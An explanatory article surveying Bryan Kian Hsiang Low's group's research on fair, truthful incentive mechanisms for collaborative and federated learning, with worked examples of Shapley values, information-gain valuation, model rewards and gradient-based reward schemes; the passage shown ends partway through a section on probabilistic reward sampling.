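# Bryan Kian Hsiang Low's work on trustworthy federated learning

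## Low's group and the problem of learning from many data owners

Bryan Kian Hsiang Low is a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore (NUS). According to SCAI's *Bryan LOW* (2025), a biography for the Singapore Conference on AI, Low is an associate professor there, the university's Associate Vice President for artificial intelligence, a deputy director of its AI institute, and director of AI research at AI Singapore, the national AI programme. Low's research group goes by the name GLOW.AI, which the National University of Singapore's *Bryan LOW Kian Hsiang* profile spells out as Group of Learning and Optimization Working in AI. The group works on many things, plant breeding and language models among them. One long-running line of its research asks how several data owners can train models together when each has its own interests, its own data and something to lose by sharing.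 (The TrustFUL laboratory at Nanyang Technological University is a separate group, and Wei Yang Bryan Lim, who also works on federated learning, is a different person.)

### One round of federated learning

Suppose three hospitals want a model that predicts which patients will return within a month of discharge. None of them has enough patients to train a good one alone, and none may hand its records to the others. Federated learning lets them train a shared model by exchanging model updates while each participant keeps its raw data. A server coordinates the work, which proceeds in rounds:

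1. The server sends the current model, which is a long list of numbers called weights, to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains that model for a while on its own patients, so the weights shift in whatever direction reduces the errors there.
3. Each hospital sends back the new weights, or only the difference from the old ones. The patient records stay where they are.
4. The server combines what it has received into a new shared model, usually by averaging, and the next round starts.

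Suppose one of the model's weights is 0.50 when the round begins, and the three hospitals return 0.60, 0.40 and 0.80. A plain average gives 0.60. If the hospitals have 1,000, 3,000 and 1,000 patients and the server averages in proportion to patient numbers, it gets 0.52, because the largest hospital returned the lowest value. The server does the same for every other weight in the model.

Technology companies adopted federated learning early. *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* (2023) gives Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, as an example, and lists savings on data collection as a benefit alongside privacy. However, keeping records with their owners does not guarantee privacy, because a model update depends on the records that produced it. *Towards FairFL Final*, a slide deck from McMaster University, warns that sending models may not fully protect the clients' data.

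Several of the best-known results from Low's group concern a different arrangement, in which the hospitals give their records to a central party they all trust. This party, which the group's papers often call the mediator, pools the data and trains on all of it at once. Both arrangements are forms of collaborative machine learning, in which several parties train models together, either by pooling data or by exchanging only updates.

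A mediator that holds all the records can train one model on Hospital A's data and another on A's and B's together, then compare them to see what each hospital added. A federated server cannot do this because it has no records to retrain on. Wu, Xu, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Data Valuation in Federated Learning*, give this as the reason federated training needs specialised methods for data valuation, which put a number on the worth of a dataset or an update. A guarantee proved for pooled data therefore does not automatically hold for a federated system, so it is worth checking which setting each paper covers.

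### From fusing models to giving owners a reason to take part

The group came to this subject from robotics and sensing. In 2015, for instance, Chen, Low, Yao and Jaillet studied city fleets of shared vehicles that predict traffic and demand, including variants in which each vehicle communicates only with its neighbours. The vehicles in a fleet may have different data, but they serve the same goal, so there is no reason to withhold any of it.

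*Collective Online Learning of Gaussian Processes in Massive Multi-Agent Systems* (Hoang, Hoang, Low and How, 2019) extended this kind of cooperation to very large numbers of agents. Its framework, COOL-GP, uses Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that predict an unknown quantity and estimate the uncertainty of the prediction. Each agent receives its own stream of data and compresses it into summary statistics, using an encoding that all the agents share. This encoding lets an agent update its summary with little computation as new data arrive, and merge it with other agents' summaries even when their models have learned different settings. Agents pass their summaries to one another across a sparse network, so they need no server. In experiments, COOL-GP scaled to thousands of agents and still worked when messages were lost or some agents had much less information than others.

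COOL-GP still requires everyone to use the same family of model. *Collective Model Fusion for Multiple Black-Box Experts* (Hoang, Hoang, Low and Kingsford, 2019) removes this requirement. One hospital might have a decision tree and another a neural network, and neither may see the other's patient data or the inside of its model. Each can only submit a case to the other's model and receive a prediction. Hoang and colleagues had to work out how such black-box experts can learn one another's predictive behaviour, in what form they can share what they have learned, and how to turn it into a consensus prediction. In a follow-up on experts trained for different tasks, Hoang, Lam, Low and Jaillet (2020) describe the usual method in this literature as training an open imitator of each black box and then fusing the imitators.

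NUS AI Lab's *Decentralized Federated Learning* presents COOL-GP and black-box fusion as two ways for multiple data owners to learn and fuse their models. Both methods assume that the owners want to do so.

Sim, Zhang, Chan and Low (2020), in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, started from the opposite assumption, that parties share data only when they get enough in return. Sim, Tay, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Incentives in Federated Learning*, list reasons for reluctance, including the expense of collecting and processing data, the work of computing and communicating updates, and the risk to privacy. These matter more when the beneficiaries are competitors. At a minimum, a participant will want individual rationality, the requirement that nobody ends up with less than it could achieve alone. The 2020 paper also chose an unusual form of compensation, the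 model reward, which is a trained model whose quality depends on the party's contribution. Much of the group's later work on joint training varies this idea.

### Three things that "fair" can mean

When rewards differ, someone has to decide which differences are fair. A book chapter by Lin, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024), also called *Fairness in Federated Learning*, separates three notions of fairness, and the hospital example shows how much they differ. Suppose Hospital A contributes 3,000 patient records and Hospital B contributes 300.

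One notion is that joint training should benefit both hospitals similarly. Another is that each hospital should benefit in proportion to its contribution, so A, which contributed more, should gain more. The third is that the model's predictions should not be biased against a group. For example, the model should not miss a larger share of readmissions among older patients than among younger ones. It could have this bias at both hospitals, however they divide the gains.

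These can conflict. Ordinary federated learning gives A and B identical copies of the final model, even though A contributed more. Giving B a weaker model corrects this, but B's patients then get worse predictions.

Most of the group's own mechanisms pursue collaborative fairness, or benefit in proportion to contribution, so that participants who contribute more receive more valuable rewards. *Collaborative Bayesian Optimization with Fair Regret* (Sim, Zhang, Low and Jaillet, 2021) instead addresses a concern closer to similar benefit. When parties search together for the best setting of a costly process, one party may bear larger losses along the way than the rest. *INO-SGD* (Tian, Fan, Sim and Low, 2026) addresses a problem closer to biased prediction. When the owners of sensitive records, such as positive cases of a stigmatised disease, demand stronger privacy, the trained model may serve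 similar patients poorly.

The emphasis on contribution has critics outside the group. In *Fairness in Federated Learning: Fairness for Whom?*, Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025) object that research in this field optimises narrow measures, such as equal performance and contribution-based rewards, and overlooks how harms arise over the whole life of a system. The objection has some force. A rule that ranks hospitals by what they contributed does not account for why B has so few records, or for the patients who live near B. But if A leaves because it gains nothing, B's patients lose the shared model altogether, and collaborative fairness is meant to prevent that.

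### The Shapley value

To reward contribution one has to measure it, and the group's usual tool is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory. It needs a number v(S) for every coalition S, a coalition being any subset of the participants, considered as if it trained a model alone. The number might be the accuracy of that model on test cases. A participant's Shapley value is then its marginal contribution averaged over every order in which the participants could join. For participant i among n participants,

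φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. The second bracket is what i adds by joining S, and the first is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Let A be worth 7 alone and B worth 5, and let the two together be worth 8. An empty coalition is worth nothing.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
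|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 7 | 8 − 7 = 1 |
| B first, then A | 8 − 5 = 3 | 5 |
| Average | 5 | 3 |

So A's Shapley value is 5 and B's is 3. The two hospitals' separate worths add up to 12, but their joint worth is only 8, so 4 units of what they know overlap. The Shapley value subtracts half of this overlap from each hospital's separate worth.

The Shapley value is appealing because it is the only rule that meets four conditions, which Li, Liu, Yu and Low (2026) list in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* as linearity, consistency, equal treatment and efficiency. Efficiency means that the values add up to the worth of the whole group, as 5 and 3 add up to 8. Equal treatment means that two participants who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value. Li and colleagues also show that the Shapley value is not always reliable for identifying which participants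 help, and they attribute this to linearity.

The values are also hard to compute because, in principle, every coalition needs its own trained model. Two hospitals form 3 non-empty coalitions, ten form 1,023, and twenty form more than a million. This is why so many of the group's papers are about estimating the values without training all those models.

In the example, A and B could each have had more alone (7 and 5) than their Shapley values (5 and 3). If they were dividing a sum of money worth 8, neither would join. But a model, unlike money, can be copied, so rewards made of models do not have to add up to 8. The reward rules for pooled data build on this property.

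### Data-centric AI, and what "trustworthy" covers

The group's *Research* page lists federated learning and incentives under "Agents in ML", and data valuation and unlearning under "Data-Centric AI". Valuation connects the two themes. Sim, Xu and Low (2022) point out in *Data Valuation in Machine Learning* that the same kind of calculation can set fair compensation for a data owner and find noisy or misleading training examples.

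*Data-Centric AI in the Age of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wu, Qiao and colleagues, 2024), a position paper, argues more broadly that researchers give data too little attention. It grew out of a grant of about S$4 million that Low's group won with the researcher Pang Wei Koh. Data shape a language model during training and also during use, since examples in a prompt steer the output. The paper calls for work on data benchmarks and curation, on attribution (tracing an output back to the data behind it), on transferring knowledge between models, and on the context a model receives during use. Attribution is closest to the hospitals' problem, because nobody can reward a data owner, or honour a request to remove the data, without knowing whose data made a difference.

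Low's NUS profile lists "Trustworthy AI" as a research area. In his group's work on joint training, the term covers the fair measurement and reward of contributions, as well as truthfulness, robustness, privacy and unlearning. Because a hospital might pad its dataset with copies or noise to appear to contribute more, the group aims in some papers for truthfulness, which means that a participant does best, in expectation, by submitting data that reflect what it really knows. In others, it studies how training can withstand participants that break down or attack it. For privacy, the group often uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record's or one user's data can change what a system releases. Unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model, so that an owner can withdraw its contribution when it leaves.

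The group's *Publications* page lists well over a hundred papers since 2015. Most are on subjects other than joint training, but twelve show the scope of the group's work on it.

| Authors | Year | Venue | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoang, Hoang, Low and How | 2019 | AAAI | How can a very large number of agents merge models that they keep updating from their own data? |
| Hoang, Hoang, Low and Kingsford | 2019 | ICML | How can owners combine models when none may look inside another's? |
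| Sim, Zhang, Chan and Low | 2020 | ICML | Which model should each party get in return for the data it pools? |
| Xu, Wu, Foo and Low | 2021 | NeurIPS | Can one value a dataset without a validation set, and without paying for duplicates? |
| Xu, Lyu, Ma and colleagues | 2021 | NeurIPS | How can a federated server judge and reward each participant's updates during training? |
| Fan, Ma, Dai and colleagues | 2021 | NeurIPS | Can agents learn a joint policy when some of them fail or attack? |
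| Dai, Low and Jaillet | 2021 | NeurIPS | Can participants tune a costly system together and keep each user's data private? |
| Lin, Xu, Ng and colleagues | 2023 | ICML | Can rewards follow contribution without leaving poorer participants behind for good? |
| Sim, Zhang, Hoang and colleagues | 2023 | NeurIPS | What should a party's demand for privacy do to its reward? |
| Wu, Mohammadi Amiri, Raskar and Low | 2024 | ICLR | Can a server hand out model rewards in every round and still bring everyone to the best model? |
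| Sim, Fan, Tian and colleagues | 2026 | ICML | Can one mechanism reward contribution fairly and also make honesty the best policy? |
| Zhang, Bui, Verma and colleagues | 2026 | *Machine Learning* | How can a federation remove one participant's influence completely and quickly? |

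## Valuing pooled data and rewarding its owners fairly

Before a mediator can compute Shapley values, it must assign a value to each coalition's data. In *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020) chose not to use the validation accuracy of a model trained on the data, because the parties would have to agree on the validation set, the unseen cases used to test the model. They give the example of two private hospitals that pool their diabetes data. One cares most about accurate predictions for female patients and the other about young patients, so it is hard to find a mix of test patients that suits both. The patients each hospital sees may also change over time.

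When Sim and colleagues valued the same datasets with different validation sets, the values varied widely, and parties whose data looked unlike the test cases got much lower ones. *Data Valuation in the Absence of a Reliable Validation Set*, by other researchers, reports the same sensitivity. Sim and colleagues concede that accuracy would be the better measure if everyone could agree on a validation set.

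### Information gain

Their alternative is to measure how much a dataset reduces uncertainty about the model itself. This requires a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for its parameters (the prior) and narrows that range as it learns from data. The value of a coalition's data is the information gain,

v(S) = H(θ) − H(θ | D_S)

where θ stands for the parameters, D_S is the coalition's data, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty before training and the second is what remains afterwards.

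Suppose a model has one unknown parameter, and each record measures it with random error. If the prior variance and the error variance are both 1, the information gain from n records is ½ ln(1 + n). Three records are worth 0.69 and fifteen are worth 1.39, so doubling the value of three records takes five times as many. More data never lowers the information gain, but a party's data adds less to a large coalition than to a small one, provided the parties' data are independent once the parameters are known.

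### From values to model rewards

Sim and colleagues give practical reasons for rewarding parties with models instead of money. Hospitals mainly want better predictions, there may be no revenue to pay them from, and an owner of valuable data may be unable to afford a fee to join. Since models can be copied, their values need not add up to a fixed total, and the mediator could even give everyone the best model. The only limit is that no party's model can be worth more than v(N), the value of all the participants' data together.

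Within this ceiling, at least one party should get the full model, since withholding it from everyone would be wasteful. The rule should also be fair, meaning that a party that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing, parties that add the same get the same, and a party that adds more gets more. These conditions exclude some simple rules, such as giving each party a model worth as much as its own data. Under that rule, the owner of a small but unusual dataset would get little, however much the dataset helped the others.

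The rule that Sim and colleagues propose is

r(i) = (φ(i) / φ_max)^ρ × v(N)

where r(i) is the value of party i's model, φ(i) is its Shapley value, and φ_max is the largest Shapley value of any party. The parties choose ρ (rho), a number from 0 to 1. The party with the largest Shapley value always gets the full model, and ρ determines how far the others fall behind.

In the earlier example, the data is worth 7 for hospital A alone, 5 for hospital B alone, and 8 for both together, so the Shapley values are 5 for A and 3 for B.

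| ρ | Value of A's model | Value of B's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4.8 |
| 0.92 | 8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6.2 |
| 0 | 8 | 8 |

At ρ = 1 the rewards are proportional to the Shapley values, but B gets less than the 5 it would have on its own. B breaks even at about ρ = 0.92 and gains at any lower value. At ρ = 0 both hospitals get the best model, even though B contributes less. Lowering ρ makes the rewards less proportional but increases the total benefit. A's model doesn't get worse, although A may still object if B is a competitor. Lowering ρ can also make the collaboration stable, meaning that no group of parties could all get better models by leaving to train together.

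If the hospitals choose ρ = 0.5, the mediator has to produce a model for B worth about 6.2. It adds random noise to the outcomes in A's records, leaves B's records clean, and trains B's model on both. Without noise, the model is worth 8. Unlimited noise would make A's records useless and leave the model worth 5, which B had already. An algorithm searches for the noise level that gives 6.2. B cannot improve the result by training on its own records again, because the model already uses all the information in them. The mediator adds noise rather than leaving out some of A's records because there are too many possible subsets to search, and perhaps none gives exactly the right value.

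In the one-parameter model, suppose B has three records and A has twelve, with all fifteen together worth 1.39. Adding noise of variance 3 to A's records raises their error variance from 1 to 4, so the twelve carry as much information as three clean ones. B's model is then worth ½ ln(1 + 3 + 3), or 0.97, which is between the 0.69 that B has alone and the full 1.39.

### What the experiments found

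Sim and colleagues first simulated three parties with 250 records each. Party 1's records covered the full range of one input, while parties 2 and 3 each covered a different half, which made their data especially valuable to each other. The Shapley values were 34.6, 29.2 and 30.8. Even at ρ = 1, every party got a better model than it could train alone. But at high values of ρ, party 3 would have got a still better one by working only with party 2.

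The other tests used data on 442 diabetes patients, 1,600 training records from a California house value dataset, and a larger simulation with ten parties. The researchers partly sorted the records by one input, such as age, before dividing them, so that the parties had different amounts of unique and overlapping data. Parties with higher Shapley values generally got models that predicted better, and lowering ρ helped the rest catch up.

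Most parties' predictions improved, but in the diabetes and housing tests they got worse around 15% of the time. This can happen because a model with more information makes more confident predictions, and the score used in the tests penalises confident mistakes heavily. Predictions got worse more often when the model was poorly chosen. In one comparison on the diabetes data, they improved in 631 of 750 cases with a suitable model and in only 388 with an unsuitable one. The scheme guarantees individual rationality only in terms of information, so a hospital that joins for better predictions could end up with worse ones.

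### Copied records and false outcomes

All of this assumes that the parties are honest. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a dishonest party could exploit information gain. In the one-parameter example, a hospital with three records could submit each one twice. The formula treats the copies as independent measurements, so the value rises from 0.69 to 0.97. For the regression models in the 2020 experiments, information gain also depends only on the records' inputs, not their outcomes. The hospital could invent the outcomes to protect its patients' privacy, and its valuation would stay the same even though everyone else's models would be damaged.

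Xu, Wu and colleagues, in *Validation Free and Replication Robust Volume-based Data Valuation*, had already tackled copying in 2021. They value a dataset by its diversity, which they measure as a volume:

Vol(X) = √det(XᵀX)

Here X is a table with one row for each record and one column for each input. Two patients with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a volume of 1, while two identical patients have a volume of 0. But a hospital can increase this plain volume by copying records. If it submits the record of each of the two different patients twice, the volume doubles.

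To prevent this, Xu and colleagues divide the space of possible inputs into small cubes and replace the records in each cube with their average, which merges exact copies into one. They then multiply the volume by a factor that grows slightly with the number of records in each cube, up to a fixed limit. With one choice of settings, even unlimited copying raises the value by at most about 10%. Those settings depend on the number of original records, which nobody can observe once a party has added copies, so the method estimates it from the number of occupied cubes. Larger cubes give more protection against copying but hide real differences between patients.

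Volume is a weaker guide to prediction. In simulations with up to ten inputs, the dataset with the larger volume gave the lower prediction error in more than half of the trials, but choosing a dataset at random would succeed about half the time. *OpenDataVal* (2023), a benchmark for valuation methods, notes that volume cannot reflect the quality of the outcomes in the data, and cites earlier work that often found low-quality outcomes to be the main cause of poor results. Xu and colleagues see an advantage in ignoring outcomes when they are noisy, but this also means their method cannot detect a hospital that falsifies them.

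### Rewarding honesty with a hidden test

Sim and colleagues conclude that a valuation must depend on something the parties do not know. In their 2026 mechanism, the mediator keeps a secret validation set T and values a coalition's data as

v(S) = log p(T | D_S) − log p(T)

The data's value is the increase in the validation set's log probability once the model has learned from the data. The expected log score is highest when the model predicts the true probability. Suppose a hospital's true records imply a 70% chance that a test patient will return. The expected log score for predicting 70% is −0.61. If the hospital tampers with its records so that the model predicts 90%, the expected score falls to −0.76, because the model gives only a 10% probability to the patient staying away, which happens 30% of the time.

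The mediator then rewards each party with its Shapley value, or a similar average of its marginal contributions. Each marginal contribution is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), and party i's data affect only the first term. If the other parties' data fit the agreed model, party i maximises the expected value of that term by submitting what it really knows. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning no party can expect to gain by deviating alone. A party that corrects outliers in its raw data still counts as honest.

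The proof assumes that the parties agree on a Bayesian model and its prior, and believe that the validation set fits it. It also assumes that they trust the mediator and that none of them submits several datasets under different names.

Using Shapley values makes the payments fair as well as truthful. An earlier rule by Zheng and colleagues bases each source's payment on what its data are worth on their own. In one simulation, source 0 had 400 records, source 1 had 300 different ones, and source 2 had 250 that all duplicated records from source 0. Source 2's data were valued slightly above source 1's under Zheng's rule (0.135 against 0.131) but below them under Shapley values (0.042 against 0.049).

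Sim and colleagues compared honesty with other strategies on simulated data and on data about heart disease, power plants and blood cells. One source tried withholding half its data, adding noise, submitting three copies, or adding mislabelled synthetic records, while the others stayed honest. In the main tests, with three sources, honesty always earned the highest Shapley value. Its margin over copying almost disappeared in larger groups. With twenty sources, honesty earned 0.01608 and copying 0.01605. With six sources on the blood-cell data, copying came out slightly ahead (1.167 against 1.160), although the paper describes honesty as the best strategy there. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so it does not contradict the theorem, but a source would lose little by copying. When the validation set was very noisy, withholding or corrupting data could earn a higher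 value than honesty.

The 2026 mechanism is also in tension with the group's earlier argument. In 2020 Sim and colleagues avoided validation sets because hospitals with different patients might never agree on one. The new mechanism depends on a validation set that the mediator chooses and the hospitals cannot inspect. This secrecy stops hospitals from tailoring their data to the test, but they have to trust the mediator's choice because they cannot check whose patients the test favours.

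A variant of the mechanism needs no separate validation set. The mediator sets aside part of each source's data and tests each source only on the parts from the others. If a source were also tested on its own part, it could add strange records that only its own data predict well. The variant is less fair because two sources that contribute equally face different tests and may get different rewards. In one simulation where the mediator set aside half of each dataset, a source also did better by copying data than by being honest, so the researchers recommend setting aside less.

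The 2020 reward rule also doesn't carry over easily. It divides by the largest Shapley value, which can depend on a party's own submission, so the proof of truthfulness fails. The mediator has to fix the divisor in advance and cap rewards at the most it can give. If an honest submission would earn that maximum, a dishonest one may earn it too, as happened in one test with a source that copied its data. Rewards given as models always have a maximum, because no model can be worth more than v(N). This is partly why the 2026 paper concentrates on monetary payments.

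### How far to trust the Shapley value

Both mechanisms rely on Shapley values, which mediators usually have to estimate by sampling some of the orders in which parties could join. *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows that these estimates can be unfair even though the exact values are fair. The researchers duplicated each of 50 training examples and found that standard methods could give identical examples different values. Two hospitals with the same data could therefore get different rewards by chance.

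Zhou and colleagues relax exact fairness, guaranteeing only that the estimates meet the fairness conditions to within a stated error and with at least a stated probability. Their method tracks how reliable each estimate is and uses the next computation to refine the least reliable one. In a test with ten parties and information gain as the measure of value, its average relative error was about 1.1%, compared with 3.1% for the best standard method. However, the method needs careful tuning, and one version did worse than most of the alternatives on credit-card data. The group's *Publications* page lists a newer estimator, Adalina (Li, Yu and Low, 2026), whose running time and memory use grow only in proportion to the number of participants.

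Even exact Shapley values omit a lot of information, because they reduce the values of all the coalitions to one number per participant. Suppose two identical datasets cover older patients, two other identical datasets cover younger patients, and a model gains one unit of value for each age group it covers. All four datasets have a Shapley value of ½, so a mediator that can choose only two cannot tell from these values that one of each kind is better than two copies of the same data.

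*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of problem to explain why picking the data with the highest Shapley values sometimes works no better than picking at random. The paper's method, NASH, computes separate Shapley values for simpler goals, such as predicting a single test case correctly. It then combines them so that data count for less toward a goal that the chosen data already serve well. This made selection substantially more effective in the paper's experiments. Li, Liu, Yu and Low (2026) instead drop linearity, replacing the Shapley value with nonlinear measures that keep its other conditions, and report promising results for ranking participants.

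These criticisms matter less for setting rewards than for selecting data. In the example with four datasets, equal rewards seem reasonable. Problems arise if the mediator also uses the values to decide whose data to keep.

### Other ways to set the reward

In a 2025 paper from the group, Chen and colleagues also give higher rewards to parties that join early.

Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, keep the 2020 reward rule but measure a party's contribution by the proportion, rather than the amount, by which it improves a coalition. Their motivating example compares raising one model's accuracy from 10% to 20% with raising another's from 90% to 92%. They state incorrectly that the ordinary Shapley value would reward the second improvement more. It would reward the first more, since ten points are more than two. When the gains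 are equal, as with rises from 10% to 12% and from 90% to 92%, the ordinary value treats them alike, while the ratio-based value favours the first.

In the hospital example, adding A raises B's value of 5 by 60%, and adding B raises A's value of 7 by about 14%. The formula counts joining an empty coalition as zero, so neither hospital gets credit for what it is worth alone. At ρ = 1, B's model is worth only 1.9, compared with 4.8 under the original rule, and ρ has to fall to about 0.327 before B does as well as it would alone.

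Filter and colleagues report that weaker agents did better under their ratio-based rule in a simulation with seven agents. But at ρ = 1, their published formulas give the weakest of those agents about 13% of the top reward, against about 22% under the ordinary Shapley value, which weakens the claim that ratios favor small contributors. Their theoretical point is more persuasive. The ratio-based rule meets almost the same fairness conditions as the 2020 rule, with two slightly weakened, yet it can produce very different rewards, so parties that accept those conditions still have to decide which kind of contribution to reward.

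## Fair rewards during federated training

In *Incentive-Aware Federated Learning with Training-Time Model Rewards*, Wu, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2024) object to an earlier proposal for handing out weakened models after training. A mediator that pools data can withhold the finished model until it has worked out what each party should get, but federated participants need the current model in every round, so they all have a good copy by the last one.

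Giving everyone the same model also weakens the reason to contribute. Suppose Hospital A could clean another 1,000 patient records. The shared model would improve a little, every other hospital would get the same improvement without doing the work, and A would receive the others' updates either way. A therefore stops once its own benefit from another record is less than the cost of cleaning it, however useful that record would be to the others. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier result in which only the participant with the lowest costs ends up contributing.

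Money could compensate participants, but it usually comes after training, while participants use their own resources in every round and can leave whenever they like. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2023) note in *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning* that collecting medical scans can take months, so a hospital cannot know at the start when or how much it will be paid. Low's group therefore looked for ways for the server to reward participants during training by varying what each one receives.

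### Scoring updates by their direction

In *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning* (2021), Xu, Lyu and colleagues proposed scoring each update by comparing its direction with that of everyone's combined update. An update is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as an arrow. The cosine of the angle between the two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

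Xu and colleagues value a coalition by the cosine similarity between its combined update and the combined update of all participants. They call a participant's Shapley value under this measure its cosine gradient Shapley value, where "gradient" means an update. Computing it exactly would involve every coalition, so the server approximates it with the cosine similarity between the participant's own update and the combined update of all participants. This approximation requires no validation set or extra training.

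Each round has five steps:

1. The server scales every update Δw(i) to the same length Γ, which gives u(i) = Γ × Δw(i) / ‖Δw(i)‖.
2. It combines them as u = Σ s(i) × u(i), where s(i) is participant i's share from the previous round.
3. It scores each participant by ψ(i) = cos(u(i), u).
4. It smooths the scores over rounds by replacing s(i) with α × s(i) + (1 − α) × ψ(i), then rescales the shares to add up to 1. The experiments use α = 0.95, so one odd round changes little.
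5. It sends each participant the combined update with some of the smallest entries set to zero. The fraction of entries that participant i receives is

tanh(β × s(i)) / max_j tanh(β × s(j))

If the combined update is (0.5, −0.3, 0.1, 0.05) and a hospital has earned half of it, the hospital receives (0.5, −0.3, 0, 0). The function tanh rises almost linearly at first, then flattens near 1. The setting β determines how far into the flat part the values fall for, say, three participants with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%.

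| β | Entries for the 50% share | Entries for the 30% share | Entries for the 20% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 63% | 43% |
| 2 | 100% | 71% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | over 99% | 96% |

At β = 1, the rewards are nearly proportional to the shares. As β grows, the rewards approach those of ordinary federated learning, in which everyone gets the complete update. The participant with the largest share gets the complete update at any β.

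Xu and colleagues illustrate the scheme with five participants, each holding 600 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They gave three participants some randomly wrong labels and set β to 1.

| Participant | Wrong labels | Mean score | Entries set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.194 | 34.9% |
| 2 | 40% | 0.088 | 67.6% |
| 3 | 60% | 0.043 | 83.0% |
| 4 | none | 0.331 | 3.5% |
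| 5 | none | 0.342 | 1.1% |

The mean scores sum to about 1, so they appear to be rescaled shares rather than raw cosines. The ranking matches data quality, and the penalties are steep. A participant with 80% correct labels loses over a third of each update. The server never sends the missing entries later, so the gaps build up, and the three weaker participants finished with models increasingly far from the server's.

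### How well the scheme did on benchmarks

The main tests used two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two collections of film reviews. Xu and colleagues measured fairness as the correlation between the accuracy each participant reached alone and the accuracy it reached by training with the others. This correlation ranged from 0.83 to almost 1 across the datasets and settings of β.

The scheme improved accuracy most when ten participants held different numbers of MNIST digit classes, from one to all ten. Participants averaged 75% accuracy and the best reached 95%, compared with 53% and 93% under ordinary federated learning. With the same arrangement on CIFAR-10, they averaged 36% and the best reached 54%, compared with 32% and 47%.

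Scoring added at most 40% to the training time. A rival method that computes Shapley values from validation accuracy was slightly fairer in a few MNIST tests, but its calculations took up to 141 times as long as the training.

However, the comparison with ordinary federated learning is hard to interpret. In ordinary federated learning, all participants download the same model, so their average and best accuracy should be equal, but they were 53% and 93%. The tested models must have differed, perhaps because participants trained them further on their own data before the test.

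The fairness correlation can also be unstable, and the paper gives no error bars. In one test with five participants, it was 0.996 at β = 1.5 and −0.34 at β = 2, although average accuracy was 96% and the best was 97% both times. When all the models are almost equally good, tiny differences between them determine the correlation.

The scheme's fairness theorem guarantees that one participant's training loss in a round will be no higher than another's if the first has a larger share and its model is already sufficiently closer to the server's. The proof also requires the loss to curve equally in every direction. The neural networks in the experiments do not meet this condition, so the case for the scheme's fairness is mainly experimental.

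### When useful data look unusual

A participant can score low because its update differs from the majority's, even if that update is useful. Suppose four hospitals send the update (1, 0) and a fifth, the only one that treats a rare disease, sends (0, 1). With equal weights, the combined update is (0.8, 0.2). Each of the four scores 0.97 and the fifth scores 0.24, so at β = 1 the fifth hospital receives about a quarter of the entries. The approximation does not cause this gap, since the exact cosine gradient Shapley values are even further apart, at 0.24 for each of the four and 0.04 for the fifth.

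The shares also set the weights in the next round. The fifth hospital's weight drops from 20% to about 6%, and if all five send the same updates again, its cosine falls to 0.06. Raising β does not help the rare patients much, because β changes what the hospital receives, not how much the shared model learns from the hospital. A random update also scores close to zero in a model with many parameters. This helps the server catch participants that send noise, but the score may not distinguish noise from rare knowledge.

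Real updates change direction during training, so the damage may be temporary. In one three-participant test by Xu and colleagues, the participant whose data covered the most classes scored poorly at first, but its score soon recovered.

Researchers outside the group found a similar problem when training models on graphs, such as the structures of molecules (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Fair Graph Federated Learning via Incentive Mechanisms*). They measured each participant's contribution by leaving it out and checking the shared model's accuracy. One participant harmed the model at first but contributed the most after many rounds. Late contributors like this often had diverse data, and Pan and colleagues argue that a score based only on the direction of updates undervalues them. Their score also includes diversity, measured as the fraction of the federation's structural patterns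 that appear in a participant's data.

Pan and colleagues also used the 2021 scheme as a baseline on three graph datasets, two of molecules and one of social networks. Its fairness correlations were 0.75, 0.38 and 0.80, compared with 0.70, 0.26 and 0.78 for ordinary federated learning and 0.79, 0.48 and 0.91 for their own method. The scheme's lead over ordinary federated learning is smaller than the variation between runs, and on every dataset at least one method without a reward scheme did better than the scheme. The scheme did not repeat its strong results on images, but the test was not neutral, because Pan and colleagues were promoting their own method and had to adapt the scheme to graphs.

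Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism in *Towards Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning Under Imbalanced Covariate Shift*. They say that existing methods often overlook imbalanced covariate shift. Covariate shift means that participants have different kinds of inputs, as hospitals with different patients do.

### Giving stronger contributors the latest model more often

Rewards in proportion to contribution can widen the gap between participants. A hospital with poor data, for example, gets a poor model and may leave, even though its data would have helped the others. Lin and colleagues wanted to reward strong contributors without leaving any participant permanently behind. They also found that sparsified updates could keep participants' models from converging, and that rewards based on the scores from the first few rounds could be unfair because those scores are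 unreliable.

Their method begins with a measuring phase, in which participants train together without special rewards. The server scores each participant, again by how well its updates align with the others', and averages these scores until a statistical test no longer detects a change in the averages. In the experiments, this phase lasted about a fifth as long as the next one.

The server then fixes the scores. In each later round it makes k random draws, and the chance that a draw picks participant i is

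P(i) = exp(ψ(i)/β) / Σ_j exp(ψ(j)/β)

where ψ(i) is now the average score. This β plays a similar part to the one in the 2021 scheme, but on a different scale. At β = 1/150, a lead of 0.01 in the score makes a participant about 4.5 times as likely to be drawn. At β = 1, the same lead raises its chance by only 1%.

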